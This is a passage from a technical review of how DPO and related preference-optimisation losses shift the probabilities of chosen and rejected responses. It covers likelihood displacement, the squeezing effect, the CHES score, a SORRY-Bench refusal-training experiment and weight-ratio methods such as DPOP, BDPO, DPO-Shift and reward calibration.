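| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No | Yes, Yeah |
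| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96. When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which are separate tokens because they differ in capitals or a leading space. Some of it went to words that contradict the chosen one when the two tokens had similar meanings.

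These figures are less dramatic than they look because each measures the fall from a high point in training to a later low point. The chosen token often ended more likely than it began. In an appendix, Razin and colleagues list the tokens whose probability had risen most since the start of training after 5, 25 and 100 steps. In the Gemma-2B runs with No over Never, the probability of No was on average 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start. In the OLMo-1B runs with Yes over No, the probability of Yes was 0.87 above its starting value at step 5 and still 0.18 above it at step 100. By the before-and-after definition, these runs show no displacement, although the chosen token lost probability for part of the run while the loss kept falling.

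The harmful gains were also mostly brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, Yes had gained 0.40 in probability by step 5 in all eight reported runs. By step 25, a variant of No had gained 0.90 and Yes was no longer among the top gainers. In the Llama-3-8B runs, Maybe, No and Never each appeared among the top gainers in only one of five runs at step 5, and in none by step 25. But ordinary preference training uses each pair only once or a few times, so the early steps may be more relevant than the later ones.

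The experiment shows that several proposed causes aren't necessary. Tajwar and colleagues had suggested limited model capacity and the presence of many training examples, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair has neither. Rafailov and colleagues had pointed to the SFT stage, but when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without SFT, the chosen token's probability still fell by between 0.10 and 0.99. Without SFT, tokens with a different meaning no longer gained probability in OLMo-1B and Llama-3-8B, though they still did in Gemma-2B. With IPO in place of DPO, the chosen token's probability fell by between 0.01 and 0.87.

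### How token embeddings decide which outputs gain

At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding, $h$. Its output layer stores a vector for every token $z$ in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding, $v_z$. The token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $v_z$.

A DPO step on a pair of single tokens changes both kinds of vector. In the output layer, it moves the chosen token's unembedding towards $h$ and the rejected token's away from it. It also moves $h$ in the direction $v_w-v_l$, from the rejected token's unembedding towards the chosen one's. Razin and colleagues simplify the analysis by treating $h$ as something training can adjust directly, whereas a real network changes it only through its weights. Their result can be written as

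$$\Delta\log p_w\approx\eta d\Big[(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2+\langle v_w-\bar v,\;v_w-v_l\rangle\Big].$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the two tokens, $d$ is DPO's weight on both gradients, and $\bar v$ is the probability-weighted average of all unembeddings. The term with $\|h\|^2$ comes from the output layer and is never negative. The other term comes from the hidden embedding and can have either sign. Among the remaining tokens, those whose unembeddings have the largest component along $v_w-v_l$ gain the most log-probability.

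Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, No, Never and Yes, with the unembeddings in the table below, and that the hidden embedding is (0, 1). All three logits are then zero, so each token has a probability of one third. If training prefers No over Never, one small step changes the log-probabilities as follows, in units of $\eta d$:

| Token | Unembedding | Change from output layer | Change from hidden embedding | Total |
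|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−3, 0) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (−4, 0) | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Yes | (4, 0) | 0 | +5 | +5 |

"Never" is further in the negative direction than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves towards "Yes". This increases the margin by 3, as DPO is designed to do, but most of the benefit goes to "Yes", the one token that contradicts the chosen answer.

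Real unembeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and their geometry is more complicated. For all six pairs in the Persona experiment, Razin and colleagues split $v_w-v_l$ into a component along the chosen token's unembedding and a component orthogonal to it, and the orthogonal component was always longer. For No over Never in Gemma-2B, the orthogonal component had length 3.14 and the other 0.16, so almost all of the push on the hidden embedding was orthogonal to No's unembedding. Since unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, such a push can favour tokens with quite different meanings from the chosen one.

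### The disagreement over single tokens

Yuan and colleagues proved a theorem that appears to contradict these results. They show that when the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, a DPO step raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The theorem assumes that training changes only the output layer, with the hidden embedding frozen, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens.

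The frozen hidden embedding explains the disagreement. If $h$ is fixed, the second term in the equation disappears, and what remains can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove this for any starting probabilities, so the chosen token's rise doesn't depend on those probabilities being even. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the probabilities are even, as Yuan's theorem requires. "No" gains 1 unit if only the output layer learns, but loses 1 unit if the hidden embedding learns too.

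The experiments conflict less than the theorems seem to. In Yuan's test on GPT-2, the probability of the chosen label rose when the label was a single token. In most of Razin's runs, the probability of the chosen token also rose at first, and fell only as DPO kept training on the same pair.

Razin and colleagues also show how other training pairs can lower a chosen token's probability. The pairs can contradict each other directly, when a token is the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for Yuan's longer GPT-2 responses, since the same label was right for some tweets and wrong for others. But pairs can also interfere without contradicting each other. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is No, and another prompt's pair prefers Sure over Yes. If the model already gives Sure a higher probability than Yes on the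 first prompt, training on the second pair tends to lower the probability of No on the first. This effect requires the two prompts' hidden embeddings to have a positive inner product, which was true of every pair of prompts Razin and colleagues checked in the Persona subset.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues derive an expression for the change in the chosen response's log-probability that includes inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses. Each inner product has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at those positions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets. They therefore set all of them to 1, which gives the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

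$$\text{CHES}=\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2.$$

Here $s_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $s_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. For example, if $s_w$ = (2, 1) and $s_l$ = (3, 3), the score is 9 − 5 = 4. If $s_l$ is (1, 1) instead, the score is 3 − 5 = −2.

The CHES formula closely resembles the gradient condition. Under DPO, the chosen response's probability falls when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_w\|^2$ is positive, and CHES replaces the gradients with sums of hidden embeddings. It therefore takes much less compute, since it needs only one forward pass through the data. But the substitution leaves out the unembeddings and the varying coefficients, so the score is better for ranking pairs than for predicting exactly when a chosen response's probability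 will start to fall.

Razin and colleagues tested the ranking on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They scored every pair and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each group for one pass, or 16 updates. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of the outcomes exactly in every model. The chosen responses gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring group and lost a great deal in the highest-scoring one. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

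They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the final hidden embeddings alone. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs, and the chosen responses gained log-probability in almost every group.

Part of the CHES score's success may come from response length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. For Llama-3-8B, one of the highest-scoring pairs has a 210-token chosen response and a 425-token rejected one, while one of the lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token chosen response and a 16-token rejected one. Longer responses also tend to have larger gradients,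 and a large gradient for the rejected response makes the probabilities of both responses more likely to fall under DPO. Comparing CHES with a ranking by length difference alone would show how much the embeddings add.

### Training a model to refuse

In the Persona experiment, a model's answer had no practical consequences. Razin and colleagues also looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training, using SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the prompts. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to rank answers with the same label. They then ran DPO on these pairs solely to make the models refuse.

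On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As in the No over Never example, lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one, and compliant answers became more likely.

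They tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the DPO loss. The second replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal that people had labelled. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses for each remedy.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
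|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering produced better refusal rates than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. The SFT term raised the probability of the chosen responses themselves but did less to increase refusals in general. So the fall in the chosen log-probability didn't cause the harm by itself. The filtered data favours pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, and there the lost probability evidently went to other refusals, where it did no harm.

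One weakness of the comparison is the small size of the filtered set. The training split had about 370 prompts, so 5% is only about 18 pairs. If the filtered runs also made a single pass through their data, they involved far less training than the others. Training on 18 random pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right ones. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more.

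Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. This fits the idea that similar responses are the problem, whatever their content. The result comes from two small models from 2024 and one kind of data. Razin and colleagues don't claim it is universal, and note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign.

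### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a different account of where the probability goes. They describe a *squeezing effect*, in which training that pushes down an already unlikely output moves probability to whichever output was already the most likely.

The effect follows from the softmax function. When a training step lowers the log-probability of one output, that output's logit falls and the other logits rise in proportion to their outputs' probabilities, so the logits of the most likely outputs rise most. For example, suppose four outputs, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If a step of size 1 on the logits pushes down D, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, while D's falls by 0.95. The table shows the new probabilities and two other cases.

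| Output | Before | D pushed down | A pushed down | DPO, C over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.219 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.238 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.016 |

When training pushes down D, A's probability rises by about 0.108, though D started with only 0.05. The rest comes from B and C, which training never targeted. C loses more than a quarter of its probability, and would even if it were a good answer. When training pushes down A, the other three all gain.

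For a small step, an output other than the rejected one gains probability only if its probability plus that of the rejected output exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.435 here. When D is the rejected output, A meets this condition (0.65), but B (0.30) and C (0.15) don't. The condition is easier for every other output to meet when the rejected output is likely, and harder for the rest when the distribution is concentrated on one output.

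This is why the source of the rejected response matters. An off-policy rejected response often contains tokens that are unlikely under the model being trained, while the model usually gives high probability to the tokens of a response it wrote itself. Ren and Sutherland argue that off-policy DPO therefore has a stronger squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why on-policy variants of DPO often perform better. Ren and Sutherland also say that the most likely output gains more when the rejected one is unlikely, but for a fixed starting distribution it gains less, because an unlikely output has little probability to lose. In the example, A would rise to 0.795 if training pushed down B instead of D. However, pushing down an unlikely output lowers the probabilities of the bystanders more. C falls to 0.072 when training pushes down D,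 but would fall only to 0.080 if it pushed down B.

### Testing the squeezing effect

To see where the probability went in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of responses outside the training data, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

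During off-policy DPO, nearly all the tracked responses became less likely. The rejected response's probability fell faster than its rephrasings' did, and the chosen response's fell more slowly than its rephrasings' did. However, the total log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was faster than the rise in the chosen response's own log-probability during SFT, from −130 to −90.

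This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the most likely tokens at successive positions don't necessarily form a coherent response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration may explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases. Eight passes is also far more than many developers use, and in several of Ren and Sutherland's models the probability of the chosen response rose at first and fell only later.

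More SFT before DPO made the decline steeper. The squeezing account predicts this, because SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes rejected responses relatively less likely. Rafailov and colleagues had reported the same trend in *From r to Q*.

Ren and Sutherland also kept the loss the same and changed the starting point. They ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the new model's answers with those of a model that had ordinary SFT. Before DPO, the new model won about 47% of the comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six passes, 67% and 54%. These results support the account, although the extra SFT data may have helped in other ways.

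### Can squeezing explain displacement?

Ren and Sutherland propose that squeezing causes chosen responses to lose probability under DPO. Razin and colleagues object that the chosen token's probability can't fall in the setting where Ren and Sutherland analyse squeezing, a single token with a frozen hidden embedding, because the push on the chosen response cancels the squeeze.

The last column of the four-output table shows the cancellation. When DPO prefers C over D, C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the other two don't change. C's probability more than doubles, and A, which gained from the squeeze, now loses. In terms of the chosen and rejected weights, the change in the logit of an output $i$ that is neither chosen nor rejected is

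$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(d_l-d_w)\,p_i.$$

If a loss gives the chosen and rejected responses equal weight, as DPO and IPO do, the net squeeze is zero. If the rejected response has more weight, the squeeze moves probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones. SimPO gives the rejected response twice the weight of the chosen one when the chosen response is twice as long, so half of the squeeze from the rejected response would remain. With an SFT term, the chosen response has more weight and the effect reverses.

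The cancellation is exact only at the first position where the two responses differ, because the model predicts both tokens from the same context there. After that, the contexts differ, so a push against an unlikely token in the rejected response has no matching push in the same context. Squeezing can therefore occur there even under DPO, and the shared network can spread its effects to other responses. This makes squeezing a plausible contributor to displacement in long responses, but the single-token argument doesn't establish that it is one.

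The SORRY-Bench results suggest that squeezing isn't the main cause in every case. The on-policy pairs should have kept squeezing weak, yet the likelihood of their chosen responses fell sharply. With the gold pairs, which came from a variety of other models, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose. The learning rate was five times lower for the gold pairs, which explains some of the difference in size but not the difference in direction. The similarity between the two responses in a pair explains both results better than the likelihood of the rejected response does.

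*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to models that process images as well as text, and traces the effect to rejected responses that are too easy to dismiss. DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ should shrink the updates for such pairs, but according to this analysis it often doesn't shrink them enough. Pushing down rejected responses also has benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measures the two halves of DPO's gradient separately, and finds that late in training the half that pushes responses down influences how the model behaves on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

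### Displacement, entanglement and squeezing

Recent papers sometimes use these terms interchangeably. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses both "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the probability of preferred responses. It attributes the fall to the push against rejected responses and finds that this push is amplified along the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature.

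Likelihood displacement is an outcome of training, gradient entanglement is a coupling between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses, and squeezing is a way of redistributing probability.

Displacement, squeezing and entanglement can each occur without the others. In the example with No, Never and Yes, the chosen token's probability falls although all three tokens are equally likely, so there is no most likely output for squeezing to favor. If the chosen response is itself the most likely output, squeezing raises its probability and there is no displacement. Two responses with a positive inner product are entangled even when the weight ratio is inside the disentanglement band and both responses' probabilities move in the intended directions.

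The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Making rejected responses more likely before DPO addresses squeezing, but it wouldn't help a model that is learning to prefer one refusal to a nearly identical one. Removing pairs with high CHES scores addresses the similarity between chosen and rejected responses, but some of the remaining rejected responses may still be very unlikely.

### The same loss on different pairs

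DPO had a weight ratio of 1 in all of these experiments. It raised the probability of the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest CHES scores and lowered it in the pairs with the highest. It made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less likely to refuse when most training pairs contained two refusals, but not when each pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal. A classification based only on a loss's weights would put all these runs in the same class.

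DPO doesn't always lower the likelihood of chosen responses, which rose in the low-scoring groups. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites an argument that the fall is inevitable, because the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model can only fall as the trained model moves away from it. The size of that fall equals a KL divergence, which is never negative. But chosen responses aren't a random sample from the reference model, because an annotator picked them over others. The average over chosen and rejected responses together can fall while the chosen ones become more likely.

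A classification that predicts displacement therefore needs information about the pairs and the model as well as the loss. The CHES score provides some of this information for losses with a ratio of 1. For other ratios, the gradient condition suggests multiplying the squared term by the ratio, which gives $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\tfrac{d_w}{d_l}\|s_w\|^2$. The earlier pair with a score of 4 under DPO would score 9 − 10 = −1 under a loss with a ratio of 2, and so have a lower risk of displacement.

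## Changing the weights as a test of the gradient account

If the weights make chosen responses less likely, changing only the weights should change both probabilities predictably. When the two gradients have a positive inner product, a higher weight ratio should leave the chosen response more likely than DPO does and lower the rejected response's probability by less. Several methods published between 2024 and 2026 change the weights and so test this prediction, although their developers mainly wanted better models.

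### Protecting the chosen response with DPOP and BDPO

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its reference value. The penalty should therefore limit how far that probability falls, but not raise it steadily. The ratio of 501 below the reference value comes from Yuan and colleagues' version of the formula, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=50$. *Rethinking DPO* also multiplies the penalty by $\beta$, which makes the ratio $1+\lambda$, or 51.

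A toy experiment in the same paper fits this prediction. It used a small network with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which were outside the training data. DPOP kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling, but for one prompt the chosen probability stayed almost exactly at its reference value. As with DPO, some of the responses outside the training data remained too likely.

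*Rethinking DPO* proposes a different remedy, bounded DPO (BDPO), which changes the rejected side of the loss. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained model's probability and the reference model's:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

The mixture cannot drop below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. Once it reaches this minimum, the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

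The paper explains BDPO's advantage by the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability, which grows without limit in DPO but not in BDPO. As in the earlier analyses of DPO's slopes, this growth cancels in the parameter update, so the weights on the log-probability gradients give a better explanation. Differentiating the BDPO loss gives a chosen weight of $\beta\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid, and a weight ratio of

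$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=1+\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,e^{-\Delta_l}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the ratio starts at 2 and reaches about 56 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 4. If the gradients stayed fixed, the ratio would settle at the upper edge of the disentanglement band, where the rejected log-probability stops falling and the chosen one keeps rising. For gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.1, that edge is at 10, and the ratio would reach it once the rejected log-probability had fallen by about 2.2.

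BDPO also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the gradients. If the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. With $\lambda=0.5$, its log-probability can therefore fall by at most 0.69. The proof assumes the dataset has only one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the probability of an individual chosen response can still fall below this bound.

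*Rethinking DPO* compares the losses on a real model, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The table combines the trajectories from that training with benchmark scores from separate runs. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Loss | Weight ratio | Chosen | Rejected | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
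|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Fell | Fell further | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 1, higher after a fall | Rose | Fell | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with SFT term | Rises as the margin grows | Rose towards 100% | Fell towards 0% | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 2, then rises | Rose | Fell | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

All three modified losses reversed the fall in the probability of the chosen responses. Models trained with DPOP and BDPO stayed close to the reference model, while those trained with DPO, with or without an SFT term, moved far from it. The SFT term's gradient never fades, which explains why the model trained with it kept moving away from the reference model.

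The rejected response's fall under the SFT term is harder to explain by the ratio alone. As with CPO, the ratio is at least 11 at common settings, which would often put it above the band, where both responses rise. But 100 passes can bring a chosen response close to certainty, leaving almost no probability for any other response. As the chosen response nears certainty, its gradient also shrinks, which moves the band up until even a high ratio can be inside it.

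BDPO beat DPO by 1.6 to 2.5 points in all three comparisons, two on IFEval and one on GSM8K. DPOP helped the small model but scored slightly below DPO on the larger one. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Scaling the rejected log-ratio

DPOP's and BDPO's ratios change during training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one value. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, made a simpler change. They multiplied the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$:

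$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w-f\Delta_l]\big).$$

The rejected weight becomes $f$ times the chosen weight, so the ratio is $1/f$ for every pair. DPO is the case $f=1$.

The theorem compares one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same model. After the step, the chosen log-probability is higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$. The margin differs from DPO's by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$, which is usually negative, so the margin is usually smaller. The result is exact only for the first step, when both log-ratios are zero, because afterwards the two losses also have different sigmoid factors.

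For Llama 3-8B before any preference training, the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, so a smaller $f$ should help the chosen response in most pairs. The difference $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2$ was negative for 81.7%. For the remaining 18% or so, the inner product was at least as large as the squared length of the rejected gradient, so a small DPO step would not lower the rejected response's probability. Because the pairs differ in these ways, no single ratio suits the whole dataset.

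They then trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.99. As $f$ decreased, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses rose, and the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly. This is among the clearest confirmations of the gradient account, because the experiment changes only $f$, the ratio stays fixed throughout training, and the log-probabilities move as predicted across a range of values.

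The size of the effect is more surprising. Yang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the chosen test responses, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token. Perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with $f=0.95$, so the typical token became about four times as likely, although the weight ratio had changed only from 1 to about 1.05.

The one-step equations don't explain so large a difference, but the shape of the loss suggests a reason. Suppose both log-probabilities fall by 200, with $\beta=0.1$. DPO's loss doesn't change, because the margin is the same. With $f=0.95$, the quantity inside the sigmoid drops by 1, so the loss rises and its gradient favors undoing the shared fall. With $f=1.05$, the same quantity rises by 1, so the shared fall lowers the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried $f=1.05$ on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text. Small differences in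 the weights can add up over a run because DPO is exactly at the boundary between losses that increase with a shared fall and losses that decrease with it.

Better-protected chosen responses didn't always mean better answers. GPT-4o graded the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions scored out of 10:

| Model | Before DPO | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.75$ | $f=0.8$ | $f=0.9$ | $f=0.95$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
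| Llama 3-8B | 5.64 | 6.12 | 6.44 | 6.73 | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.51 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 5.88 | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.87 | 6.73 | 6.88 | 6.88 |

At $f=0.5$, where the chosen responses were most likely, both models scored well below their DPO-trained versions. Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings per model, including schedules that change $f$ during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, so picking the best setting afterwards makes the method look stronger than it is. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge was given the dataset's reference answer and instructions to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a model that gives the chosen answers more probability.

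### Calibrating the ratio during training

Yang and colleagues suggest choosing $f$ separately for each pair according to its gradients, but leave this to future work. Chen and colleagues do something similar with *reward calibration*, which measures the gradients during training and adjusts the weights to match. It works with any of the losses in their comparison, and each update has four steps:

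1. Compute the loss's own weights and their ratio, $r=d_w/d_l$.
2. Measure the lengths of the two gradients and set the target ratio to $r^*=\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$.
3. Compute the correction $\alpha=\sqrt{r^*/r}$.
4. Multiply the chosen weight by $\alpha$ and divide the rejected weight by $\alpha$.

The new ratio is $\alpha^2r = r^*$, the centre of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale, which leaves the most room for random fluctuation in either direction. At this ratio, $d_w\|g_w\|=d_l\|g_l\|$, so the push for the chosen response and the push against the rejected one are equally long. Equal pushes separate the two responses whenever the cosine is below 1.

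The code rescales the gradients without changing the value of the loss. It replaces the chosen log-probability $z_w$ with $\alpha z_w+(1-\alpha)\,\text{sg}(z_w)$, where $\text{sg}$ (for "stop-gradient") marks a copy that the software treats as a constant. The two terms add up to $z_w$, but only the first contributes to the gradient, so the gradient through $z_w$ is $\alpha$ times its usual size. The code does the same to the rejected log-probability, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$.

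In the earlier example, the chosen gradient had length 1, the rejected gradient had length 1.5 and the cosine was 0.8. DPO's ratio of 1 was below the band. Calibration sets the ratio to 1.5, with weights of about 1.22 and 0.82:

| Update | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.020 | −0.105 | +0.085 |
| Calibrated DPO | +0.024 | −0.037 | +0.061 |

The chosen response now rises, at the cost of slower growth in the margin.

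Measurements from single batches are noisy, so Chen and colleagues average the logarithms of the weights and gradient lengths over recent batches and limit the correction according to the current cosine. Changing the amount of averaging made little difference. The method added about 3% to training time for Mistral-7B and 18% for the small Pythia-410M, where they trained every parameter.

The trajectories are strong evidence for the gradient account because calibration corrects errors in both directions. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO's ratio was often too low and both responses fell, while CPO's was often too high and both rose. Calibration raised DPO's ratio and lowered CPO's, and both moved closer to the intended pattern, in which the chosen response holds steady or rises and the rejected one falls, usually after a short initial phase. Simply giving the chosen response more weight could explain the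 change in DPO but not the one in CPO.

The prediction didn't always hold. When Chen and colleagues calibrated CPO on Mistral-7B, the likelihoods of both responses sometimes fell briefly, even though the ratio was near the centre of the band. They point out that the band describes a single instant and doesn't guarantee a steady trend. It also describes a small step on one pair, so interference between pairs or the AdamW optimiser could produce such exceptions.

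### Benchmark results for reward calibration

The effect on output quality is much less clear. The table shows average benchmark scores without and with calibration, over six benchmarks for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and four for Pythia-2.8B. DIL-LSIF belongs to the same family as DIL-BCE.

| Loss | Mistral without | Mistral with | Qwen without | Qwen with | Pythia without | Pythia with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
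| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 | 29.17 | 29.53 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 | 28.30 | 28.72 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 | 29.63 | 28.28 |
| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 | 36.38 | 45.12 | 45.35 | 27.36 | 28.78 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 | 27.13 | 28.44 |

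The two largest gains, 12 points for DPO and 20 for DDRO on Mistral-7B, probably come from faulty runs or faulty evaluations. Without calibration, the two models have identical scores on three benchmarks: 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BBH and 22.70 on ARC. Two different losses are unlikely to produce the same three scores to two decimal places unless both models give essentially the same uninformative answers. The ARC score is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the MMLU-Pro score is also close to chance, since its questions have up to ten options.

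The DPO model's other scores are normal. It scored 37.60 on GSM8K without calibration and 38.21 with it, and the differences on the remaining two benchmarks were also tiny. A model that had really collapsed could not solve arithmetic problems as well as before. But DDRO scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, so that run may have failed entirely.

Another result makes a real collapse of DPO even less likely. After two passes through the data, uncalibrated DPO averaged 36.84 on Mistral-7B, slightly above the 36.13 of what appears to be the starting model. The calibrated version averaged 36.93. Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as calibration stabilising weak runs. The failures appear in the version published at ICML 2026. Repeating the one-pass runs with several random seeds would show whether DPO is unstable after one pass.

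Without those two rows, calibration changed the Mistral averages by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. Most changes on Qwen were similarly small, and the standard errors on individual benchmarks range from about 0.4 to 3 points. The largest gain on Qwen was 1.33 points, for DIL-BCE. Its probabilities were already moving as intended, so the gradient account does not predict this gain.

The Pythia-2.8B results support the gradient account better. The ratios for DPO, SimPO and TI-DPO had often fallen below the band, and calibration raised these methods' scores by 1.3 to 2.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.56%, compared with 51.43% for DIL-BCE, which needed less correction. But DDRO had the highest average on Pythia even though its ratio was outside the band, and calibration lowered its score by 1.35 points.

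Calibration gives every loss the ratio $r^*$. Losses that use the same log-probabilities then differ only in the size of their steps, so the trained models should become more alike. The gap in score between the best and worst losses in the table did shrink, from 3.1 to 1.3 points on Pythia and from 1.8 to 0.7 on Qwen. We would expect this if much of the difference between losses came from their ratios, though seven losses and two models are a small sample.

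### Weighting individual tokens

The methods so far treat the rejected response as a unit, but a wrong answer usually contains correct steps and ordinary wording that a good answer would share. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) measures how much pushing down such tokens would interfere with the chosen response and reduces the push accordingly.

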